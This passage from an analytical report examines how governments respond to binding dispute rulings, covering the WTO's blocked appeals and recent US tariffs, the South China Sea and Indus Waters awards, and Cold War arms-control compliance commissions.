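Some governments still accept rulings against them. In a WTO statement, director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said that members had brought 22 cases in two years (*DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, EIN Presswire, March 2026). They had adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties had resolved eight other disputes themselves. These figures give some support to her claim that the system still functions, but members use it much less than they did. They filed 55 cases between the end of the Appellate Body and October 2026, according to The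 Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year, compared with an average of about 24 before.

Settlements may also depend less on law than they used to. In July 2026 a panel issued its report on China's complaint about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles. The two governments have repeatedly asked the other members to postpone adopting it while they negotiate, most recently until 17 December. If the talks fail, either government could block adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

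In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the 1994 rules, which lets members agree to binding arbitration. Participants promise to take any appeal in a dispute with each other to three arbitrators from a shared pool. The WTO's usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to the arbitrators' award.

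By March 2026 the arrangement covered 61 of the WTO's 166 members, including the 27 EU states, and its arbitrators had decided two appeals. The first, decided in December 2022, concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, decided in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries. Two appeals in six years is few, but Okonjo-Iweala argues that the arrangement is valuable mainly because its members promise not to appeal into the void. That promise does not bind countries outside the arrangement, including the United States, India and Indonesia.

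The EU also prepared to act alone. Since February 2021, its law has allowed it to retaliate against a government that loses a panel case, appeals to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear cases, and refuses arbitration. The EU would do this without the WTO's permission, but only after a panel had heard both sides.

### The 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs

On 8 March 2018 President Trump ordered tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a 1962 law on threats to national security. They took effect on 23 March, with temporary exemptions for the EU, Canada, Mexico and some others. China retaliated on 2 April with tariffs on about $3 billion of American goods, and filed a WTO complaint three days later. The United States ended the exemptions for the EU, Canada and Mexico on 1 June. Mexico retaliated on 5 June, the EU on 22 June and Canada on 1 July. On 16 July the United States filed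 its own complaints against the retaliation.

Both sides imposed tariffs before any panel had ruled, and each said that Article 23 did not prohibit this. The United States relied on GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel can only note that a government has invoked it.

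A panel first ruled on this question in April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but a government has wide freedom to decide what its security then requires, provided it acts in good faith. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

The retaliating governments argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge of imports. WTO rules sometimes let affected exporting countries respond to a safeguard without waiting for a ruling.

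On 9 December 2022, almost five years after the tariffs began, panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had cited excess steel production around the world, but the panels did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations. The United States said that it would not let the WTO judge its security, and on 26 January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. On 16 August 2023 another panel ruled against China's retaliation. It found that China had no right to respond under the safeguard rules because the United States had not adopted its tariffs as safeguards. China appealed to the same empty Appellate Body that September.

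None of these rulings became binding, and the countries that obtained relief did so by negotiating. Canada and Mexico reached deals in May 2019, under which the United States lifted its tariffs and they lifted theirs. In October 2021 the EU accepted a deal that let it export a limited quantity to the United States tariff-free, and it suspended its retaliation.

Governments probably retaliated so quickly because rulings took a long time and brought no compensation, and because the United States was likely to ignore any ruling on its national security. The loss of the Appellate Body cannot explain the speed, because it still had enough members to hear cases in the spring of 2018.

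An earlier steel dispute went differently. In March 2002 President Bush imposed steel tariffs as safeguards. The EU challenged them and threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. The Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and Bush lifted them within a month. The EU had a credible threat and a ruling to justify it, and Bush had not claimed a right to be the only judge of whether the tariffs were justified.

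### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In his second term President Trump restored the steel and aluminium tariffs in full and extended tariffs to almost all imports. He based the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies. Canada and China filed WTO complaints in early 2025 and retaliated. China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125% before the two sides agreed a truce in May.

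Most other governments negotiated with the United States. The United Kingdom, Japan and the EU had all reached deals by the end of July 2025, and the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports. They had little to gain from the WTO, where a case could take years and the United States could block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. Many of them also depend on the United States for their defence, which probably made retaliation less attractive.

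American courts stopped some of the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law does not let a president impose tariffs, because its power to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overturns “Reciprocal” and “Trafficking” Tariffs Imposed Under IEEPA* (2026). The Court considered only the president's powers under American law. The government stopped collecting the tariffs within days, and by August it had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?*. A WTO ruling would not have produced refunds, but these went to the importers who had paid the tariffs, not to foreign exporters.

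The ruling also left governments unsure what they had gained from their deals, because the United States had offered, as its concessions, cuts to the tariffs that the Court struck down. Mondaq's *SCOTUS IEEPA Decision* (2026) suggested that governments could revise the deals to cover whatever tariffs came next.

The administration announced replacement tariffs on the day of the ruling. It first used Section 122 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows a general tariff for up to 150 days, to impose a 10% tariff until 24 July (The National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies*, 2026). The US trade court ruled against this tariff too, but an appeals court let it continue until it expired.

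In July the administration returned to Section 301. It accused 60 economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour and imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on them. The tariffs apply to 86 countries if each EU state is counted separately, and these countries supply 99.4% of US imports, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trumps latest global tariffs face trade court challenge*. Small businesses and Democratic-led states told the trade court on 30 September that forced labour was a pretext for restoring the old tariffs, and that officials had not made proper findings about each country. The government replied that it had analysed every country. The challengers were still arguing their case on 21 October, according to *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* (Moroses, 2026).

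The pressure may have had some effect on forced labour. Canada proposed a stricter law in June 2026, about a week after a preliminary American report criticised its record, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn’t Going Away*. In its trade agreement with the United States, Canada had already promised to bar goods made with forced labour, but by October it had blocked only two shipments. The United States could have brought a case under that agreement instead of imposing tariffs.

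Brazil has both negotiated and litigated. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly for political reasons, and Brazil complained to the WTO in August. In that complaint, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute regarding US tariff measures*, Brazil accused the United States of seeking redress through tariffs instead of the WTO's procedures, which Article 23 forbids. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States used Section 301 to impose a 25% tariff over six issues, including digital payments, ethanol and deforestation. It also added the 12.5% forced-labour tariff, and Brazil filed a second complaint on 27 July 2026.

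The two tariffs affect about $9.3 billion of Brazil's exports, or 23% of its sales to the United States, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* reports that China asked to join the consultations and the United States refused. The talks failed on 25 September. On 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel, as the rules allow. It cannot block a second request, which Brazil can make on 17 December. Even if Brazil wins completely before the panel, the United States could leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. Brazil belongs to the interim appeal arrangement, but this will not help it because the United States has not joined. Brazil has kept seeking a deal with Washington.

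### Reform talks

In June 2022, WTO ministers set the end of 2024 as the deadline for restoring a working dispute system. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the talks and produced a full draft in February 2024. His government reportedly dismissed him a week later. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over that May, but the members missed their deadline. Their positions have moved closer only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and no progress has been reported on that issue since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

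Ministers discussed wider WTO reform in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful result. A WTO General Council meeting in October also ended without decisions (McLoone, 2026). The WTO (2026) described the discussions later that month as more substantive and focused. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in them but little prospect of agreement so far. Members are discussing dispute settlement separately, as it is not one of the four main subjects of these talks.

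One option considered on 27 October was to make panel reports final. The losing party could then no longer block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case, but it would also lose the protection against panel mistakes that the Appellate Body was meant to provide. The change would need the consent of the United States, which would have to accept binding rulings on its tariffs again.

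## Binding awards that one state rejects: the South China Sea and the Indus

China lost a case over the South China Sea, and India lost one over the Indus rivers. Governments can block a WTO ruling by appealing it, but the treaties China and India had joined make an award final without appeal. Both governments refused to attend, and both deny that the awards have any legal force.

### Suing China without its agreement

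The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a 1982 treaty with more than 170 parties, divides the sea into zones. A coastal state controls a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and has sole rights to the fish, oil and gas in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 miles. An island generates both zones if it can sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own. A rock that cannot do so generates only a territorial sea, and a reef that is underwater at high tide generates neither.

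States that join the Convention also agree that another member may take them to a binding referee. They can name a preferred forum, such as the ICJ. If two states have not named the same forum, either can begin arbitration under Annex VII of the Convention once they have exchanged views on how to settle the dispute. China and the Philippines had not named a forum, so this rule applied to them.

Article 298 lets a member exclude disputes over sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, military activities and certain kinds of law enforcement, as well as disputes that the Security Council is handling. China excluded all of them in 2006. Ownership of islands falls outside the Convention altogether. The Philippines filed its case on 22 January 2013, the year after it lost control of Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs west of its main island. To stay within these limits, it asked whether the Convention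 permitted China's claims, what zones the reefs could generate, and whether Chinese ships had acted lawfully. It did not ask who owned the reefs or where the boundary ran.

China replied that it did not accept the arbitration, and it never appointed a representative, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration*. The Permanent Court, an organisation in The Hague, provided the secretariat for this case and the Indus case but did not decide either case, although news reports often say it did.

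An Annex VII tribunal has five members. Each side names one, and the two sides choose the other three together. If the respondent names nobody within 30 days, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fills the seat. The president also appoints the other three if the parties cannot agree. The Philippines chose a German judge. China stayed away and so gave up its influence over who would decide the case, and the president, Shunji Yanai, chose the remaining four arbitrators. China later complained that Yanai was Japanese and that Japan had its own island dispute with China.

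Under Article 9 of Annex VII, arbitrators can proceed when one party is absent, but before ruling for the other side they must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. China published a position paper in December 2014, and the tribunal treated it as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on it in July 2015. The tribunal also hired its own experts on coral reefs and navigation to check the Philippine evidence. The Philippines paid China's share of the costs as well as its own.

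### The award of 12 July 2016

The tribunal's final award was unanimous, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016). Its best-known finding concerns China's claim to historic rights to the resources inside the nine-dash line, which Chinese maps draw around most of the South China Sea. According to the Peace Palace Library's summary, *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*, the arbitrators reasoned that most of these waters had been high seas before the Convention. Ships from any country could fish there, so Chinese fishing did not show that China had ever had the right to keep others out. Any historic rights to resources that China did have ended where they conflicted with the Convention's zones.

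The tribunal also found that no feature in the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets, could generate an exclusive economic zone. Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal were therefore part of the Philippine zone, and China had no overlapping claim to the waters around them. This made much of China's conduct there unlawful. China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, built an artificial island on Mischief Reef and severely damaged coral. It had also wrongly kept Filipino fishermen out of Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal said they, like Chinese and other fishermen, had traditional rights.

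China's exclusions under Article 298 did keep the tribunal from ruling on one dispute, the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, because it involved military activities. The Philippine navy had deliberately grounded an old ship there in 1999 and kept marines on board, and Chinese vessels were obstructing their supplies.

### Why China calls the award void

One of the three legal objections in China's 2014 paper was that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the Convention does not cover. The tribunal answered that it could decide what zone a reef generates without deciding whose reef it is. Another objection was that the questions were inseparable from drawing a sea boundary, a subject China had excluded. The tribunal replied that a boundary is necessary only where two states' zones overlap, and that whether a zone exists at all is a separate question.

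China's remaining objection was that the Philippines had promised to negotiate, especially in a 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The tribunal considered the declaration a political document and found nothing in it that ruled out arbitration.

The objection about boundaries is the most serious. If one large Spratly island had generated an economic zone, that zone could have overlapped with the Philippine one, and the tribunal would have lost jurisdiction over much of the case. Its findings about Chinese conduct therefore depended on its strict test of what counts as an island. Under that test even Itu Aba, which has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison, is legally a rock. Several legal scholars have criticised the test, and other countries claim large zones around islets that might fail it. China could have raised this objection before the tribunal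 and chosen one of the arbitrators.

But a questionable finding does not make the award void. Article 288 of the Convention makes the tribunal the final judge of its own jurisdiction, and China accepted that rule when it ratified the Convention in 1996. China's more recent statements go further than its 2014 paper. *Philippine side hypes up South China Sea arbitration again* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China's embassy in Manila accused the tribunal of fabricating China's positions and getting the facts wrong. The following month, the foreign ministry said that China accepts no third-party settlement in the South China Sea, according to *China trashes international law* (Tibetan Review, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with China's membership of the Convention, because states accept third-party settlement when they join.

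The United States, the other leading power in AI, has also refused to obey a binding judgment. In 1984 the ICJ ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case over US support for the Contras and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States then stopped taking part in the case, withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and never paid compensation under the 1986 judgment.

### What happened at sea

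Relations between China and the Philippines improved at first. President Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken office two weeks before the award, chose not to press it because he hoped for Chinese investment. On the day of the ruling, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs (2016) called only for "restraint and sobriety". That October, after Duterte had shelved the award and visited Beijing, China let Filipino boats fish around Scarborough Shoal again, though not inside its lagoon.

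It did not last. Filipino fishermen say Chinese vessels have since used water cannon against them and cut their anchor lines, according to The Straits Times' *A decade after historic ruling, Philippine fishermen say driven away* (2026). One of them has not been to the shoal since 2022 and now drives a motorised tricycle taxi. Another told Khaleej Times, in *10 yrs after South China Sea ruling* (2026), that he spent $4,000 on fuel and supplies for his last trip there, more than five years ago, and caught no fish.

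In June 2024, a Filipino sailor lost a finger when the Chinese coast guard intercepted a mission to supply the ship grounded at Second Thomas Shoal. A month later, the two governments agreed on a provisional arrangement for such missions, without either giving up its legal position. They were less flexible about Scarborough Shoal. In November 2024, the Philippines passed a law defining its maritime zones in line with the award, and within days China published baselines (the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea) around the shoal. China has also proposed a nature reserve there. In 2026, it put a floating barrier across the lagoon's entrance but removed it after the Philippines protested.

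The award has not made China give up any reef or claim, but it has affected the Philippines and its partners. Philippine officials credit it with strengthening their legal position and deepening defence cooperation with the United States, Japan and Australia, The Straits Times reports. The United States at first only urged both sides to respect the ruling, but in July 2020 it adopted the tribunal's view of China's maritime claims. Washington also says it must defend Philippine ships and aircraft if they come under armed attack in these waters, according to WTOP News' *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (2026). That commitment comes from a 1951 defence treaty, so the Philippines would have it without the award.

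### Three ways to settle a dispute on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India controls the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan receives most of the water from the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which flow through Indian-controlled territory first. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if they use the natural flow and store little water. The treaty limits their design because an upstream country with large reservoirs could cut off its neighbour's water at planting time or release it as a flood.

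The World Bank helped to negotiate the treaty and has a small role in its dispute system, which offers three procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Indus Commission | One commissioner from each country | Any question about the treaty | An agreement, if they can reach one |
| Neutral expert | An engineer whom the governments choose, or the World Bank if they cannot agree | A list of technical subjects, including dam design | Binding decision |
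| Court of Arbitration | Two arbitrators from each side and three neutral umpires | Legal disputes and questions outside the expert's list | Binding award |

The drafters planned for governments that would not cooperate. If the two sides cannot agree on the three umpires, they draw lots to decide which outsiders will choose them. Either the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the rector of Imperial College London chooses the engineer. But if a government refuses to name its own arbitrators, nobody else can fill those seats.

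Pakistan used the neutral expert for the first time in 2005, over India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab. The expert, Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, accepted most of the Indian design in 2007 but required India to lower the dam's height above the waterline, raise the turbine intakes and cut the working storage by about 13%. Both governments accepted his decision.

In 2010 Pakistan brought its dispute over India's Kishenganga plant to a Court of Arbitration, the first under the treaty, and India took part. The court temporarily stopped some construction. In 2013 it allowed India to divert the river through the plant but required it to leave at least nine cubic metres of water a second for Pakistan. It also barred India from emptying reservoirs at future plants to flush out sediment, a technique that Lafitte had approved at Baglihar.

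These cases show that India and Pakistan could obey a referee despite their hostility, but neither case required India to give up much. It built both plants, with changes it could accept. Pakistan lost on the main question in both cases, and it had no better way to limit the dams.

### Two referees at once

The next dispute was over the design of the Kishenganga plant and of a larger one, Ratle, on the Chenab. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015, withdrew the request, and asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016. It had reason to prefer a court, because the Kishenganga award had been much more favourable to it on reservoir flushing than Lafitte's decision. India then asked for a neutral expert on largely the same questions.

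The World Bank feared contradictory rulings and suspended both requests in December 2016. The governments could not agree on a single procedure, and in October 2022 the Bank appointed both an expert and the chairman of a court. India worked with the expert and boycotted the court. It argues that the treaty sends technical questions to the expert first and does not provide for parallel proceedings on the same issues.

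The treaty prevents a question from going to a court while an expert is dealing with it. In July 2023 the court unanimously rejected India's objections, because no expert had been dealing with these questions when Pakistan filed its request. The court's reading fits the text, but India had a reasonable complaint about fairness, since Pakistan had first chosen the expert and then switched to the court. There was also a real risk of contradictory decisions, which the court has tried to reduce by ruling on general legal questions and leaving the expert to judge the two designs.

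India has never appointed its two arbitrators. The court therefore has five members: the three umpires and the two whom Pakistan chose.

### The treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join an independent investigation. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. In May the two countries exchanged military strikes for four days.

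India had other reasons too. Since January 2023 it had been asking to renegotiate the treaty, citing population growth, its need for clean energy and improvements in dam technology, and it accused Pakistan of refusing to talk.

"Abeyance" is not a term in the law of treaties, so its legal effect was unclear. The court first ruled, on 27 June 2025, that it could still hear the case. *Supplemental Award in Indus Waters Case* (2025), from the Pakistani institute IPRI, explains that international tribunals normally judge their jurisdiction as of the day a case begins, and cites the suit that Nicaragua filed just before Colombia's exit from the Pact of Bogotá took effect. Without this rule, any respondent could end a case by leaving the treaty once it expected to lose. The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan welcomes the Supplemental Award announced by the Court of Arbitration* (2025)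 claimed that the ruling confirmed the treaty was still in operation, but the court had ruled only on its own authority.

On 8 August 2025 the court interpreted the treaty's rules on hydroelectric plants and held that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's unrestricted use. Indian engineers must design plants within the treaty's exceptions, even where best practice would favour a different design, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025). Another award, on 15 May 2026, dealt with how much water the reservoirs may hold. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reported that India called the court's decisions "null and void".

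The court heard Pakistan's arguments about the status of the treaty in April 2026. India did not answer its invitation to the hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The court took India's reasons from its letters and public statements instead, and on 31 August it unanimously rejected them all. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out its reasoning:

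- The treaty stays in force until both governments replace it, and sovereignty gives neither of them a right to leave.
- Pakistan did not break the treaty by objecting to Indian dams, because the treaty lets it object, or by declining to renegotiate, because nothing obliges it to. The court also found letters in which Pakistan had offered to discuss changes.
- Support for terrorism, even if India could prove it, would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with water.
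- India could have foreseen some of the changes it cited, and none had radically altered its obligations.
- The suspension did not qualify as a countermeasure, partly because it disabled the treaty's own dispute procedures and would make it difficult to resume normal performance.

The award's point about terrorism follows established law but is politically its weakest part. India argued that it should not have to share water with a state that, in its view, sponsors attacks on its citizens. The court could only tell India to pursue this complaint elsewhere, but no other tribunal has jurisdiction to hear it.

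The court also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels on the Ratle dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. India had scheduled most of this work to finish before the ruling, and removing reinforced concrete afterwards is slow and expensive. The expert's decision is due in July 2027, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026). The Indian Express reported that the expert's process had stopped after April 2025, but the court assumed in its order that he will finish.

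India answered that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects. On 20 November 2026, as the Pakistani minister Musadik Malik arrived in Delhi for a regional forum, India's foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position (NDTV's *Absolutely No Change* (2026)). Two days later, Malik said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to, according to Republic World's *Pakistan Minister Musadik Malik Evades Responsibility for Past Indus Waters Treaty Remarks*.

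So far the suspension has probably hurt Pakistan's access to information and its security more than its water supply. India no longer shares construction schedules voluntarily. In 2025 it also began enlarging the reservoirs of two plants, apparently its first physical step outside the treaty, according to Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). But analysts told Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, that India lacks the dams and canals to hold back the western rivers and would need years or decades to build them.

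### What an award is worth when the loser stays away

Some governments have boycotted a case and later given the other side part of what it wanted. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and refused to appear when the Netherlands began an Annex VII arbitration. It released the crew and then the ship anyway, and in 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle, about half of what the tribunal had awarded. France ignored an ICJ case that Australia and New Zealand brought in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but announced the following year that it would stop them. Neither state had to concede much. Russia gave up a ship and a modest sum, and France could continue testing underground, whereas China and India would have to concede far more.

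When the stakes are this high, an award works mainly through its influence on other governments. Indonesia, which has its own fishing dispute with China, cited the 2016 award in a note to the UN in 2020. On the award's tenth anniversary, 14 countries called it "final, legally binding, and definitive", according to The Independent News' *Philippines marks 10 years since South China Sea ruling* (2026). Support was narrower than the number suggests, because the 14 were the Philippines, the United States and other American allies or close partners, with no Southeast Asian country besides the Philippines.

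India's record shows how far such support depends on interests. In 2014 it accepted an Annex VII award that gave Bangladesh most of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal. In 2023 it joined the Philippines in calling for adherence to the South China Sea award, issued by a tribunal that China had boycotted. India says its case differs because the World Bank set up the Indus court unlawfully, but China also says that the tribunal in its case had no authority. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, told Krishnan that the Indus ruling gives Pakistan "a moral edge" and will make it harder for India to justify its position abroad. No group of states comparable to the 14 has yet formed behind Pakistan.

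An award may also help in later negotiations, because the winner can offer not to press it. The Philippines did roughly this under Duterte, and got limited access to a shoal where the tribunal had found that its fishermen had a right to fish. Pakistan could use the Indus awards in a similar way if India wants a new treaty. The awards set out Pakistan's existing rights in detail, and India would have to offer something in return for changing them.

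But a clear legal victory can make compromise harder for the winner. China and the Philippines agreed in 2018 to explore for oil and gas together, and Manila ended the talks in 2022, citing its constitution. The award had probably made a deal harder to defend at home, since the tribunal had found that the resources in much of the area belonged to the Philippines alone. *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary* (Chen, 2026) reports that China's ambassador in Manila maintains that the ruling still harms relations. He has an interest in saying so, and the timing does not support blaming the award for the conflict itself. China took control of Scarborough Shoal before the Philippines sued, and it built most of its artificial islands before the tribunal ruled.

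The evidence that litigation hardened the dispute is better for the Indus. India first demanded changes to the treaty in January 2023, two days before the court's first meeting, and its complaint was about the parallel proceedings. A disagreement about dam design had become one about who should decide it. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian analyst, told Krishnan that India is now "contesting the authority of the treaty's dispute-settlement mechanism itself". But India did not suspend the treaty until after the Pahalgam attack, more than two years later, and it might have done so without any court case.

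Construction at Ratle will test the award's influence more directly. If India pours concrete above the court's limits before the expert rules, the order will have failed even to preserve the status quo. If India stays below those limits, it may be quietly complying while denying that it has to, though an ordinary construction delay would look the same from outside.

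## United States–Russia arms control: commissions without a referee

The United States and the Soviet Union never gave an outsider the kind of authority over their disputes that China and India later defied. From 1972 they signed a series of treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and Russia took over the Soviet side in 1991. Either government could take a complaint of cheating to a commission of officials from both governments, which met in private and could settle nothing unless both sides agreed.

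### What the commissions could do

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Both governments feared that a country with good defences might risk striking first, and that any new defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Either side could raise a suspected violation, and the other decided how much information to give in reply. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), and it published its proceedings only if both sides agreed.

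Two later treaties copied this model.

| Commission | Treaty and main limits | In force | How a complaint began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty: two missile defence sites each, later one | 1972–2002 | At one of at least two sessions a year, or at an extra session that either side requested |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | Either side requested a meeting |
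| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START: 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 2011–2026 | At one of two sessions a year, or at an extra session that either side requested |

The Special Verification Commission could also agree on ways to make the INF Treaty work better, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission could discuss whether New START covered a new kind of weapon, but neither could decide a disputed case.

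To find violations, each government relied mainly on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide its own activities. These promises were important because, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI observed in 1985, surveillance technology had developed much faster than the law on it. They were also a compromise for Washington, which had been asking for more since 1946, according to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency. The INF Treaty also allowed on-site inspections, but only until 2001. New START allowed up to 18 a year.

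The Standing Consultative Commission worked best on small ambiguities. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles during tests, a possible sign that the Soviet Union was turning an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence. The United States raised this in the commission in early 1975. Soviet officials denied any violation, but the tracking soon stopped. The two sides later wrote down what counted as testing a radar "in an ABM mode". Under their text, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission*, future doubts go back to the commission for a "mutually acceptable" answer.

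### Why neither side wanted a referee

A referee would have needed evidence, and the best evidence came from satellites and signals interception, whose capabilities both governments kept secret. Even a complaint made in a private meeting revealed something about what the complaining government could detect.

The Soviet Union generally refused to let international courts judge it, and neither superpower was likely to let outsiders decide a question that affected its survival. Both also had reason to doubt that a ruling would help them, since nobody could have enforced it while each could veto any action by the Security Council. Each treaty let a member leave at short notice if it thought its supreme interests were in danger, so each side's real protection was its ability to leave and build more weapons.

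Privacy let a government quietly stop a doubtful activity without admitting that it had broken the treaty. The Soviet Union apparently did this with its air-defence radar. But privacy also kept allies and legislators from judging which side was right when the commission failed.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American intelligence identified a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. A large inland radar could help guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, the rule was meant to give the other side advance notice of a nationwide missile defence.

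The United States raised the issue of the radar in the commission that autumn. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, a use the treaty allowed. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later his administration dropped the qualification. The Soviet Union also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped modernising those two, and Washington refused.

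The Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987. They found an unfinished building that seemed poorly suited to guiding interceptors, and concluded that it did not yet violate the treaty. The Reagan administration disagreed. In instructions printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, it told American delegates to the 1988 review of the treaty to seek a Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar, but they did not get one. The United States then warned that it might declare a material breach, and said it would not conclude a new treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons while the violation continued.

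Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, wanted that treaty. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Workers dismantled it over the next few years.

Later Russian accounts suggest that the Soviet military wanted early warning of missiles from American submarines in the Pacific, and chose Krasnoyarsk because building on permafrost at a lawful site would have cost more. If so, the Americans had correctly identified a violation, but the radar was not part of the nationwide missile defence they suspected.

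### The 9M729 missile

In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, a matter it had raised privately the year before. By the American account, Russia began the tests in the late 2000s and disguised them using a treaty exception that let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia allegedly flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then shorter distances from a mobile one. Either test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

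Ordinary diplomatic meetings made little progress because Russia denied the violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, which had not met for 13 years, according to *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016). The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, and the United States and Russia repeated their complaints. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet obligations under the treaty, also took part.

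Russia complained that the launchers at a US missile defence site in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, and that American armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The launcher complaint had some basis, because American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from a similar launcher. The United States replied that the version in Romania lacked the equipment to fire them. Inspectors might have been able to check this, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

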